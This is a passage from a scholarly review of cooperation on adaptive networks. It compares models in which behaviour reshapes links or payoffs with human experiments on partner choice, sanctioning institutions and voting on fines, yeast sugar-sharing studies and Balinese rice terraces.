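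Lower harvest rates also increased polarization, which Saeedian and colleagues find counterintuitive. A likely reason is that a less heavily harvested resource can support more defectors. The two camps are then closer in size and have more ties between them.

In this model, users' behaviour can turn a tie hostile, but the tie still joins the same two users, and neither can look for someone else. The model fits the broad definition of adaptive networks in *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, which includes networks whose links change only in weight.

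The model also has no payoffs, so the state of the resource changes behaviour directly. This removes the usual conflict between individual and common interests. A defector harvests about twice as much as a cooperator at any level of the stock (1.9 against 0.9), so if users copied whoever harvested more, defection would spread until the resource was gone.

In models with payoffs, having more neighbours is not generally better. *Lower network degrees promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback* derives a threshold degree below which a fixed regular network favours cooperation. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, more neighbours can help or harm the environment, depending on the payoffs and on how fast players improve or degrade it. Having few neighbours helps cooperators cluster when players copy those who are successful,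 but it makes users likely to stop changing when they act only on unsatisfying ties.

### Private stocks and links that really move

Wiedermann, Donges and colleagues (2015), in *Macroscopic description of complex adaptive networks co-evolving with dynamic node states*, combine a renewable resource with movable links and copying based on harvests. Each of 400 users has a private stock s, like a herder with a separate field, which follows

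ds/dt = s(1 − s) − Es.

The effort E is either low (1 − d) or high (1 + d), with d between 0 and 1. Under low effort the stock s settles at d, and under high effort it runs out. The harvest at any moment is Es.

Users act one at a time, after random waiting times that average T. Each acting user picks a random neighbour, and nothing happens if both use the same effort. If their efforts differ, the user rewires with probability φ, cutting the link and forming a new one with a random user who shares its effort. Otherwise, it may copy the neighbour's effort, with a probability that rises with the neighbour's current harvest minus its own. Szabó and Tőke's formula, with β = 2, gives this probability.

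On a fixed network (φ = 0), the outcome depends mainly on the waiting time. Half the users start with each effort, and all stocks start full. When T is short, everyone usually ends up with high effort and an empty stock. When T is long, everyone usually ends up with low effort. If differences in harvest are small and everyone is linked to everyone else, the share x of low-effort users follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(h_L − h_H)/T,

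where h_L and h_H are the average harvests under low and high effort. This is the replicator equation with harvests as payoffs.

With d = 0.5, high effort initially yields 1.5 and low effort 0.5. If neither user changes effort, the yields eventually become 0 and 0.25. Solving the equation for the stock, a step not in the paper, shows that the high-effort harvest falls below the low-effort one after about 1.6 time units. Users who copy one another much sooner than that spread a practice whose cost has not yet appeared. Wiedermann and colleagues estimate the critical waiting time as

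T_c = (1 + d²)/[2(1 − d²)],

which is 0.83 for d = 0.5.

Rewiring lowers this critical time. Only a fraction 1 − φ of encounters between users with different efforts can lead to copying, so the rate of copying is (1 − φ)/T. If users act every 0.5 time units on average (T = 0.5) and there is no rewiring, they copy too quickly and the stocks run out. If φ = 0.6, the rate of copying falls from 2 to 0.8 and low effort usually prevails.

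Too much rewiring splits the network into separate groups, some with low effort and some with high effort, so part of the population still exhausts its stocks. The equations predict that this split begins at φ ≈ 0.89, but the simulated networks split at somewhat lower values.

*Sustainable use of renewable resources in a stylized social–ecological network model* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2017) used the same order of updates with 500 users and found that networks split above φ ≈ 0.8. Below that, the border between collapse and sustainable use lay where (1 − φ)/T was about equal to the resource's growth rate, which was 1. The benefit of rewiring may therefore come mostly from delaying imitation, and users who did nothing instead of rewiring might do about as well. Simulating this would test whether it matters where the links go.

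Barfuss and colleagues also gave users fields of unequal size while keeping the average size constant. Greater inequality made sustainable use possible even when interactions were faster and there was less rewiring. Some low-effort users had stocks so large that they harvested more than their neighbours even early on, and others copied them. High-effort users with large fields soon lost this advantage because they depleted their stocks.

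In both models, a user who overharvests damages only its own stock. Low effort is prudent but leaves no more for others, so it is not cooperation in the sense used for the shared pasture. The models concern how quickly people learn from one another about harm that appears later. On a shared pasture, a herder who overgrazes would still take more than a neighbour who holds back, even after the grass had thinned, and slower copying could not reverse that difference.

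### Taxes, and games that change on each link

In *The physics of governance networks* (2019), payoffs also depend on whether governance actors choose to tax unsustainable harvesting. These actors and the resource users both copy successful strategies and rewire their ties towards others like themselves. When a single authority taxes all unsustainable use, a high enough rate always leads to a sustainable outcome. Replacing that authority with many governance actors who copy and rewire improves the outcome at low tax rates and worsens it at high ones.

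No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine game transitions with movable links. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) adds reputation and a third game of intermediate value. Players tend to move to the best game after both cooperate, the middle one after only one defects, and the worst after both defect. Cooperation increased both when the games differed more in value and when transitions became more likely. *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025) extends transitions to groups of three, which move to a poorer game when fewer than two members cooperate.

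*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* uses a fixed network. It sorts earlier network models by whether the environment belongs to the population, a neighbourhood or a link, and has no category for models with movable links.

### Why hubs help in one model and harm in another

Cooperating hubs protect cooperation in the multiadaptive game because they earn high payoffs and their neighbours copy them. Unequal fields have a similar effect in the model of Barfuss and colleagues. A few low-effort users prosper and persuade others, although their prosperity does not come from having many links.

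In the shared-resource model of Saeedian and colleagues, users earn nothing from their ties and do not copy successful users, so hubs gain no influence in either of these ways. Networks with hubs needed a higher average degree than random networks to save the resource, so Saeedian and colleagues conclude that hubs favour depletion.

They do not isolate the cause of the harm, but the distribution of ties may explain it. In a large network of the type they used, with an average of eight ties per user, about 72 per cent of users have fewer than eight, compared with about 45 per cent in a random network with the same average. Users with few ties freeze more easily, so the harm may come from how few ties the less connected users have.

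### The models compared

In both the multiadaptive game and the shared-resource model, the balancing rule largely determines the level at which cooperation can settle, and the network affects whether the population reaches that level.

Fast link changes prevent full cooperation in the multiadaptive game. In the model with private stocks, however, more frequent rewiring helps low-effort users until the network splits. Users in this model form new links only to others who behave as they do, unlike players in the multiadaptive game.

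| Model | What changes | Direction of rule feedback | Scope of rule feedback | Relative speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiadaptive game | Temptation and movable links | Balancing | Whole population | Strategies, links and temptation all update once per step | Half, all or none cooperate, depending mainly on the initial temptation |
| Shared resource with friendly and hostile ties | Common stock and the sign of each tie | Balancing, without payoffs | Whole population | Each tie comes up about once per unit of resource time | The resource runs out below an average degree of about 5 and survives above it |
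| Private stocks with rewiring | Each user's stock and movable links | Balancing | One user | Waiting time T and rewiring probability φ both vary | Stocks run out if copying is fast and last if it is slow; the network splits if φ is very high |

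## People who can choose their partners

The models so far specify in advance how players copy strategies and change links, whereas in experiments people make both decisions themselves. In the experiments in this section, the payoff from each kind of encounter stays the same throughout a game, so they test only link feedback and cannot show how it would combine with rule feedback.

### How people behave on fixed networks

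In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 people in schools across the Spanish region of Aragón play with their network neighbours for more than 50 rounds. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. In the other, 604 players had between two and 16 neighbours. Each round, players chose one action to use with all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing, which makes the game a weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of about 1.43.

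Simulations in which players copy successful neighbours predict high cooperation at these payoffs, particularly on the uneven network. Among the human players, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 to about 40 per cent, then slowly to about 30 per cent, and the decline was almost identical on the two networks. When the same people received new neighbours in every round, cooperation was low from the start.

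Players' choices depended on what their neighbours had done and on their own previous move. People who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. People who had defected responded less clearly, and if anything cooperated less when their neighbours cooperated more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Although players could see their neighbours' payoffs on the screen, they did not copy whoever earned most, and differences in payoff did not help predict what they would do next.

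This is evidence against the copying rule in the multiadaptive game of Lee and colleagues, where players copy only the neighbour with the highest payoff. It is weaker evidence about hubs, because the screen showed payoffs per link, while a hub in the multiadaptive game attracts imitators through its total payoff. The experiment therefore did not test whether people copy a neighbour whose total payoff is high because they have many partners. Cooperation also was not clearly related to a player's number of neighbours, but very few players had many.

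*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted the result. In its model, players behaved as people had in earlier experiments rather than imitating successful neighbours, and the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Suri and Watts placed groups of 24 on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network, and found no significant difference in average contributions. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), Grujić, Röhl and colleagues analysed the decisions of 400 players on fixed and reshuffled grids, where cooperation was again well below what the models predict.

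*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* objects that theory never predicted a general benefit from networks. In several of the experiments below, for example, help is worth twice its cost and players start with an average of three or more partners, so the rule b/c > k would not predict lasting cooperation if links stayed fixed.

### How often people can change partners

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared networks that stayed fixed, changed at random or could be altered by the players. A player who cooperated benefited all their partners equally. Cooperation declined when links were fixed, changed at random or could be changed by players only rarely. It stayed high when players could change links often, because they tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators. The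 difference between rare and frequent changes seemed to support the speed threshold found in models of link feedback.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, tested a wider range of speeds and got different results. They recruited 108 people online for 94 games of 24 players and 12 rounds each. Players began with five partners. After every round, every third round or every sixth round, they could make one, three or five changes, each either cutting a link or proposing a new one. Players chose whom to approach and could see everyone's actions in up to five previous rounds. They could cut a link unilaterally but needed the other player's consent to form one.

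When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent for most of the game, while it declined in fixed networks. Even one change every third round, or three changes per player in the whole game, raised cooperation significantly. More frequent changes raised it further, but by less and less. Wang and colleagues found no threshold in the rate of change. They suggest that their effects were larger than those of Rand and colleagues because players could choose particular partners and refuse unwanted ones. In the earlier experiment, the links a player could change were chosen at random.

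Each person played about 21 games on average, so experience may have influenced the results. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the treatments and adjusted their estimates for experience.

Players cut surprisingly few links. Cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of proposals from defectors and rarely dropped these partners later. A second set of 12 games showed that the payoffs help explain this.

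| Payoffs | R | S | T | P | Cuts as a share of all link changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1 | 10% |
| Modified | 4 | −5 | 7 | −1 | 22% |

With the original payoffs, a cooperator saved 1 by dropping a defector but gained 4 by linking to another cooperator, so players, who could make only a limited number of changes, did better by adding links. Cooperation collapsed in the last rounds, when cooperators surrounded by more and more defectors began to defect too. With the modified payoffs, dropping a defector saved 5. Cooperation was above 90 per cent for nine of the 12 rounds in seven of the nine games, and lasted until near the end.

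Incentives do not fully explain how players behaved. With the original payoffs and frequent changes, some networks had almost every possible link by the fourth round. Players had almost no links left to add and could have cut the ones that lowered their payoffs without giving anything up, but many cooperators switched to defection and kept their links.

Wang and colleagues set the payoffs before each game, so their study did not include rule feedback. Their results do suggest that rule feedback could affect link feedback, depending on which payoff changes. In the multiadaptive game, only the temptation payoff changes. A cooperator earns nothing from a defector whatever the temptation is, so raising it gives the cooperator no new reason to leave.

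### When partners change too quickly

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, found that changing links very frequently can harm cooperation. They placed each of 1,529 people in one of 90 online networks, which averaged 17 players. Players could cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperators paid 50 units per neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. In each of 15 rounds, the program picked a fixed percentage of all pairs at random and let one randomly chosen member of each pair alone decide whether the two should be linked.

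Shirado and colleagues tested nine rates, from no pairs to all pairs per round, with ten networks at each. About 65 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best when 70 per cent of pairs were selected in each round, and it visibly declined at rates of 0, 30 and 100 per cent. They attach importance only to the rise and fall in cooperation as the rate increases, not to the exact position of the peak.

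At low rewiring rates, players accepted almost any partner while links were scarce, and cooperators ended up with many defecting neighbours. At the highest rate, defectors restored links to cooperators about as fast as cooperators could cut them. Shirado and colleagues argue that cooperators who could not escape defectors then began to defect.

This may not be the whole explanation. Suppose a cooperator always cuts its link to a certain defector when it gets to choose, and the defector always restores it. Each is equally likely to be the one who chooses, so in the long run they are linked half the time for any rate above zero. The rate only affects how often the link changes. The harm at 100 per cent must therefore also depend on how people respond to the changes, for example if the constant return of defectors discourages them. Letting people refuse links, as Wang and colleagues did, would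 stop defectors from restoring links that cooperators had cut, and Shirado and colleagues expect that it would have changed their results.

They also measured how people responded to their neighbours. Cooperators had an even chance of switching to defection when about 42 per cent of their neighbours cooperated, while defectors had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when 86 per cent did. If everyone saw the same mix of neighbours and followed these average responses, cooperation would fall from 65 to about 16 per cent over 15 rounds. This calculation, which is not in the paper, ignores differences between individuals, but it shows why cooperation declines when people can respond to defectors only by defecting.

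How people respond to their neighbours may depend on whether links can change. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that selfish behaviour spread between neighbours in both fixed and changing networks, but cooperative behaviour spread only in relatively fixed ones. In the more changeable networks, people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. A copying rule estimated on a fixed network may therefore be wrong for one whose links change.

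### Fixed and changeable partners together

In *The strength of dynamic ties*, Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018) tested a mixture of fixed and changeable links, like that in the multiadaptive game. The 334 participants, students at two American universities, formed 20 groups of 12 to 24 and began each game with an average of about four partners. Cooperating with a partner cost 50 units and gave that partner 100. Players could cooperate with some partners and defect against others.

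Every group played three 12-round games in random order. In one game all links were fixed, and in another players could change any of them. In the third, about half the links, chosen at random, were fixed and the rest were changeable, and players knew which. In the two games with changeable links, players could drop one of those links after every third round and propose a link to someone else, who could refuse. In half the groups, players choosing a new partner could see how often each candidate had cooperated. Players didn't know how many rounds there would be.

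The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last three rounds.

| Links | Groups without records of past behaviour | Groups with records |
|---|---|---|
| All changeable | 92% | 98% |
| About half changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All fixed | 70% | 73% |

Making half the links changeable produced most of the benefit of making them all changeable. The gap between the mixed and the fully changeable networks may be smaller than it looks, because players who lost every link had to leave the game, which could not happen to anyone with a fixed partner. If those who left were mostly defectors, their departure raised the cooperation rate among the players who remained.

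The most informative result is that players in the mixed networks cooperated significantly more, even with their fixed partners, than players in the fully fixed networks. They cooperated with changeable partners 88.5 per cent of the time and with fixed partners 81.1 per cent of the time. After adjustment for other factors, including how the partner had just behaved, the odds of cooperating with a fixed partner were about 1.8 times as high in a mixed network as in a fixed one.

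People must have treated their fixed partners better because other links could change. Fixed partners were assigned at random and could not be replaced, so the result for them cannot be explained by players replacing their worst partners, though that could explain the high cooperation on changeable links.

Harrell and colleagues found no evidence that reputation explains the benefit to fixed partners. Exploiting a fixed partner worsens a player's record, which may put off new partners, but the benefit was about the same in groups where nobody could see any records.

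They favour a second explanation, that cooperation with changeable partners spills over to fixed ones. Cooperation with fixed partners rose in the round after each opportunity to change links, just as it did with changeable partners. Players who had just lost a partner also cooperated more with both kinds of partner, but only in the next round.

The evidence that spillover occurred is stronger than the evidence about what caused it. Players are most likely to lose a partner after defecting unusually often, and they might have gone back to cooperating even if they had kept the partner. The opportunities to change links also interrupted play, which did not happen in the fully fixed networks. A pause in which players could not change anything would show whether the interruption alone restores cooperation.

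The result supports the multiadaptive game's assumption that a player uses the same strategy with everyone. In the model, a player who learns to cooperate through a movable link therefore also cooperates with fixed neighbours. The students could treat movable and fixed neighbours differently, but did so only slightly. The result does not support the model's rule for moving links, because the students dropped partners they were unhappy with and did not take over the contacts of successful neighbours.

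Fixed networks may also support more cooperation than Harrell and colleagues found. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, by David Melamed and colleagues, reports a larger experiment, with 2,675 participants, designed to separate the effects of reputation and changing links. Cooperation was high in networks with changing links even when players knew nothing of each other's reputations. But according to Northwestern University's summary, it was equally high in fixed networks if players could choose a separate action for each partner. Harrell and colleagues' players also had that choice in fixed networks, yet cooperated less there. Both experiments found that changing links can support cooperation without reputation, but their results differ on whether changing links are needed once people can respond to each partner individually.

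### When partners are hard to judge

Players in these experiments could usually learn something about a partner for free, but in *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) they had to pay for information about new partners. Undergraduates in Lausanne began with four partners each and played for 15 rounds. In every round, they could cut one link or ask for a randomly chosen new partner. Before accepting a link, they could pay to find out whether the other player was cooperating in that round.

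| Price of information | Cooperation in the final round | Cooperators' use of information |
|---|---|---|
| Free | About 80% | 95% of possible partners checked |
| About half the gain from a cooperating partner | About 55% | Just under 80% |
| Almost the whole gain | About 35% | About 60% |

Cooperation started at just under 50 per cent at every price. Defectors almost stopped buying information once it had a price, since they lost nothing by meeting another defector. Cooperators still had a reason to buy it, because they lost points by meeting a defector, but they bought less. Defectors then got new partners more easily.

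At the middle price, where the average was 55 per cent, some groups ended with a large majority of cooperators and others with mostly defectors. This resembles the bistability in the models of link feedback, but the experiment had only 12 runs in total, too few to locate a threshold or rule out chance.

*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* finds that letting players change partners raised cooperation only among "prosocials", people who give weight to others' gains as well as their own. Prosocials cooperated more often and therefore kept their partners longer, which increased their earnings. This happened even though the players had no information about possible partners' reputations.

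Being able to leave does not help cooperation much if people cannot choose where they end up. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a partly empty grid while playing a prisoner's dilemma. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds because those at the edge stopped tolerating exploitation by defectors.

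### Cooperation in camps whose members move

Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, partners change naturally because camp membership constantly rotates, according to *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping*. In *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers*, Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012) mapped Hadza social networks and had people play a public goods game. Donations varied considerably between camps but little within them, so cooperators cluster even though the camps keep exchanging members.

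Clustering of this kind could come from partner choice, if generous people seek each other out, or from conformity, if people adjust their giving to match the camp they are in. People who move between camps would stay as generous as before under partner choice, but would change their giving under conformity. Both explanations predict the same pattern across camps at any one time, so distinguishing them requires measuring the same people before and after they move. Camps may also differ for other reasons, such as how much food is nearby.

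Two findings make conformity plausible. People in the experiments adjusted to the behaviour around them, which would produce similar donations within a camp even if nobody chose companions for their generosity. The Hadza also prefer to live with relatives, especially the wife's, so they have a reason to move that has little to do with how much others give.

Frequent movement may also weaken cooperation. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, using records of actual sharing and two experimental games. Camps with more stable membership had more reciprocal sharing. Smith and colleagues infer that people are more willing to reciprocate when they expect to meet again. Reciprocity could also cause stability, since people may stay longer in a camp where others return favours.

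### Do popular partners become more popular?

In the multiadaptive game, hubs form as well-connected players gain still more links, and the experiments give limited support to this process. By the last round of Shirado and colleagues' games, cooperators tended to have more links and more central positions than defectors. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* reports that inequality made people more inclined to seek wealthier partners, which increased inequality across the network. But a player in a group of 17 can have at most 16 partners, so games of this size cannot produce hubs with dozens of times as many links as most other players.

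*The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* followed men's cooperative relationships in the field for eight years by asking the men to name their partners. The relationships changed considerably. Men tended to name those who had named them and to cooperate with their partners' partners, which resembles the model's rule of taking over a neighbour's contact. However, men whom many others had named had 42 per cent lower odds of being named later. This is likely because helping a partner takes time, so a man with many partners has little left for another. In the multiadaptive game, by contrast, maintaining a link takes no time or effort, so a popular player can keep gaining partners without neglecting any.

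## Experiments and field cases in which behaviour changes the payoffs

The experiments in this section, unlike those on partner choice, let players' behaviour change the payoffs. Players can do this by building up or running down a resource, often without meaning to, or by changing the rules on purpose. Experiments have tested both, and both occur together in the rice terraces of Bali.

### Yeast that share sugar

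Some of the clearest measurements of rule feedback come from yeast. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013) reports experiments on yeast grown on sucrose, which the cells break down into glucose and fructose. Cooperators make the enzyme that does this, and making it slows their growth somewhat. The reaction takes place just outside the cell membrane, so the producer keeps about 1 per cent of the simple sugar and the rest drifts away to other cells. Defectors lack the gene for the enzyme and live mainly on sugar that others release.

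When cooperators are scarce, there is little free sugar, and the 1 per cent they keep lets them outgrow the defectors. When cooperators are plentiful, both types grow fast, but defectors grow faster because they do not spend resources making the enzyme. The feedback is balancing, and population density has the same role as the grass in the pasture models.

Every day, Sanchez and Gore diluted each culture 667-fold in fresh medium, so a population had to double more than nine times to keep its size. They started 60 cultures at different densities and with different shares of cooperators, and measured both for five days. The two quantities traced spirals when plotted against each other, though neither showed an obvious pattern when plotted separately. Defectors spread when populations were dense. Sugar then ran short, density fell, and cooperators recovered. A second set of 60 cultures, followed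 for eight days, spiralled in the same way. The populations settled at about 58,000 cells per microlitre, of which only 9 per cent were cooperators. Tilman and colleagues showed that, in theory, the cycles can continue without settling if the environment changes slowly enough, but the yeast did not produce such cycles.

Earlier studies missed this feedback because they reset the cultures to the same density at the start of each growth cycle. An earlier experiment with the same yeast, described in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, found that cooperators and defectors usually settled at a stable mix, as in a snowdrift game. The finding about the mix is correct, but it does not show whether the population survives.

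Some of Sanchez and Gore's populations died out even though their share of cooperators was rising. This happened below a certain density, which depended on the share of cooperators. Cooperators were outgrowing defectors, but the population as a whole was not growing fast enough to replace the cells lost to dilution.

In steady conditions, a mixed population of cooperators and defectors was only about 3 per cent smaller than one made up entirely of cooperators. But when Sanchez and Gore worsened conditions by diluting the cultures more heavily, the mixed population was much more likely to collapse.

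| Change in the daily dilution | Cooperators only | Cooperators and defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then back to 667-fold | 6 of 6 survived | 0 of 6 survived |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 survived | 1 of 6 survived |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 survived | 6 of 6 survived |

In tests with ten strengths of shock, the mixed populations could withstand only about a fifth of the dilution that pure cooperators could, mostly because they had fewer cooperators. Cooperators made up 9 per cent of the cells in a mixed population, or about 5,000 per microlitre, a twelfth as many as in a pure one. After a heavy dilution, too few remained to produce the sugar that the population needed to regrow.

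### A resource passed from group to group

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had people play a game in which each group leaves a resource to the next. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. The pool refills for another five players if the group takes 50 units or less in total; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows. A fair share is 10 units, so a player who takes more counts as a defector.

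When players decided individually, 68 per cent cooperated, but the pools soon ran out because one player could take enough to exhaust a pool. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, for example, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool. Two pools were full for the third group and none for the fourth.

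In another version, each player proposed an amount and all five then took the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Hauser and colleagues give two reasons. Three cooperators can outvote two defectors, and the vote removes the risk of exploitation for players who are willing to hold back only if others do. The share of cooperators rose to 88 per cent.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, separates the two effects. If 68 per cent of players cooperate, a random group of five has a cooperating majority 81 per cent of the time, and a pool has only a 4 per cent chance of lasting through 15 groups. If 88 per cent cooperate, the chance of a majority is 98.6 per cent, and a pool lasts through 15 groups about 81 per cent of the time. Hauser and colleagues got 84 per cent in a simulation that drew decisions at random from their data. Few pools would therefore have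 lasted under majority rule if it had not also made people more cooperative. The vote also had to bind everyone, since only 1.5 per cent of the simulated pools lasted that long when it bound three of the five players.

The experiment contains only part of a feedback loop. A group that empties the pool loses nothing by doing so, while later groups lose but cannot refill it. An empty pool is therefore an absorbing state, and the game cannot recover or cycle after a collapse.

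In a stochastic game, the same players face the results of their own choices, which in theory can help sustain cooperation. To test whether people respond to such consequences, an experiment must vary how the state changes while keeping the payoffs within each state the same. Vespa and Wilson (2019) used this design with three transition rules, one of which made the next state depend on the players' choices.

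People seem to think about future states, but not as consistently as equilibrium theory assumes. In *Cooperation in stochastic games*, Kloosterman had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a stochastic element, which made their beliefs about the future important. Once players had enough experience, they cooperated more in the versions where those beliefs predicted cooperation. But there was stronger evidence that they responded to past actions in ways inconsistent with equilibrium.

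### Moving to a group with different rules

People can also change their payoffs by choosing which rules to play under. In an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, a single choice changes both a player's rules and their partners. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment and several variations.

The 84 participants played in seven populations of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two communities. The members of each community then played a public goods game. Each member had 20 units and could contribute any number of them, and the program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members. One community had no sanctions. In the other, members could see each other's contributions after the game and pay to punish or reward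 one another. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from another member, and each unit spent on a reward gave another member 1.

Only 37 per cent of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than the others (12.7 units against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because they punished low contributors heavily. Contributions then rose in the community with sanctions and collapsed in the one without. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than defectors in the other, and players moved to the community with higher payoffs. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined the community with sanctions, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 units on average.

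Of the players who moved to the community with sanctions, 80 per cent raised their contribution at once, and 27 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. A majority also began to punish others immediately, though doing so cost them money. Payoffs therefore explain players' choice of community better than their behaviour on arrival.

Migration also changes the incentives inside each community, because the return on a contribution depends on how many people share it. In a community of n members, a player gains 1 − 1.6/n units by keeping a unit instead of contributing it. Keeping all 20 units therefore gains 12 in a community of four and 17.3 in a community of twelve. As a community grows, defecting becomes more tempting, but there are also more people to punish it. In a community of four, the other three members must spend 4 units in total to cancel a defector's gain,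 or about 1.3 each. In a community of twelve, the other eleven must spend 6, or about half a unit each.

This is the nearest experiment to a multiadaptive game, but it differs from one in two ways. First, the experimenters wrote both sets of rules in advance. Players could choose between them, but their behaviour could not change the multiplier, the price of punishment or the options on offer. In Lee and colleagues' game, past cooperation changes the temptation everyone faces. Second, players could not choose individual partners. Moving replaced all of a player's partners at once, and members could not recognise each other from round to round because the program listed them in random order.

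Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of them, the results met all three criteria the researchers had set beforehand: most players ended up in the community with sanctions, and they contributed more and earned more than those outside it. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players ended up there, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. More than half the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance to join was not a general pattern. Those who did choose sanctions still earned less at first.

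Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that the prices in the original experiment were rather arbitrary, and that nobody knows how expensive punishment can become before the community with sanctions loses its advantage. The kind of sanction matters too. In Gürerk's variations, a community that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward, while cooperation declined in a community that could only reward.

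In another of these experiments, a team leader chose between rewards and punishment. Nearly all leaders began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment. By the end, cooperation had broken down in teams with rewards, while teams with punishment kept contributing. This is closer to rule feedback than migration is, because the leaders changed the incentives of a group whose membership stayed the same, but they too chose from options the experimenters had set.

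### Voting on a fine

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, let players vote on the payoff matrix. They divided 276 students into groups of four. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with partners drawn at random from the group. The group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator and played ten more rounds.

| Payoffs | R | S | T | P | Game |
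|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fine | 50 | 10 | 60 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With the fine | 50 | 10 | 48 | 40 | Stag hunt |

The fine is so small that it makes cooperation the better choice only if the partner is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate. Fifty-three per cent of the students voted for it.

Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people, so comparing them with other groups would not isolate the effect of the vote. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore had the computer ignore the vote in randomly chosen groups and decide by chance whether to impose the fine. Students knew whether their votes had counted. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round after the decision.

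| Decision | Voted for the fine | Voted against it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group introduced the fine | 82% | 41% | 72% |
| Computer introduced the fine | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Group rejected the fine | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| Computer decided against the fine | 24% | 4% | 15% |

The fine raised cooperation whether the group or the computer chose it, but the effect was larger when the group did. The difference came from the students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent of whom cooperated when the group chose it and 58 per cent when the computer did. Since these students had all voted the same way, a difference in character cannot explain the gap. After adjusting for the mix of voters, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer did.

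A later analysis, *The Democracy Effect*, confirms the result with a different statistical method. It finds no such effect in a second experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore work by changing what people expect of each other, which matters a great deal in a stag hunt but not when each person's pay is independent of what others do.

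Even at 72 per cent cooperation, a cooperator earns 38.8 points on average and a defector 45.8. Cooperating earns more only once cooperation reaches 94 per cent. Players who copied whoever earned most would therefore drift back to defection, except in groups where nearly everyone cooperated. Yet the higher cooperation after a vote lasted all ten rounds among the fine's supporters, whose cooperation rate in each round was an estimated 20 to 32 percentage points higher than under an imposed fine.

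The experiment also linked students' past behaviour to their votes on the rules. Students were more likely to vote for the fine if they had cooperated often themselves and if their partners had seldom cooperated. With other characteristics held constant, a 10-point rise in a student's own cooperation rate was associated with about 7 points more support for the fine, and a 10-point rise in the partners' rate with about 8 points less. If everyone in a group cooperates more, however, both rates rise and the two effects almost cancel. The result shows that exploited cooperators want protection, but not that groups with little cooperation are more likely to adopt a fine. Each group voted only once, so the experiment also could not show whether groups would repeal a fine once cooperation had recovered, which a cycle would require.

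### Rice terraces that share water and pests

On Bali, farmers flood their rice terraces with water that flows down from one field to the next. If neighbours plant at the same time, they all need water at once, so those downstream may run short. If they plant at different times, pests can move from a harvested field to one where rice is still growing. *Questionnaire data analysis using information geometry* explains that flooding fields together deprives the pests of food. Each farmer's harvest therefore depends on when the neighbours plant.

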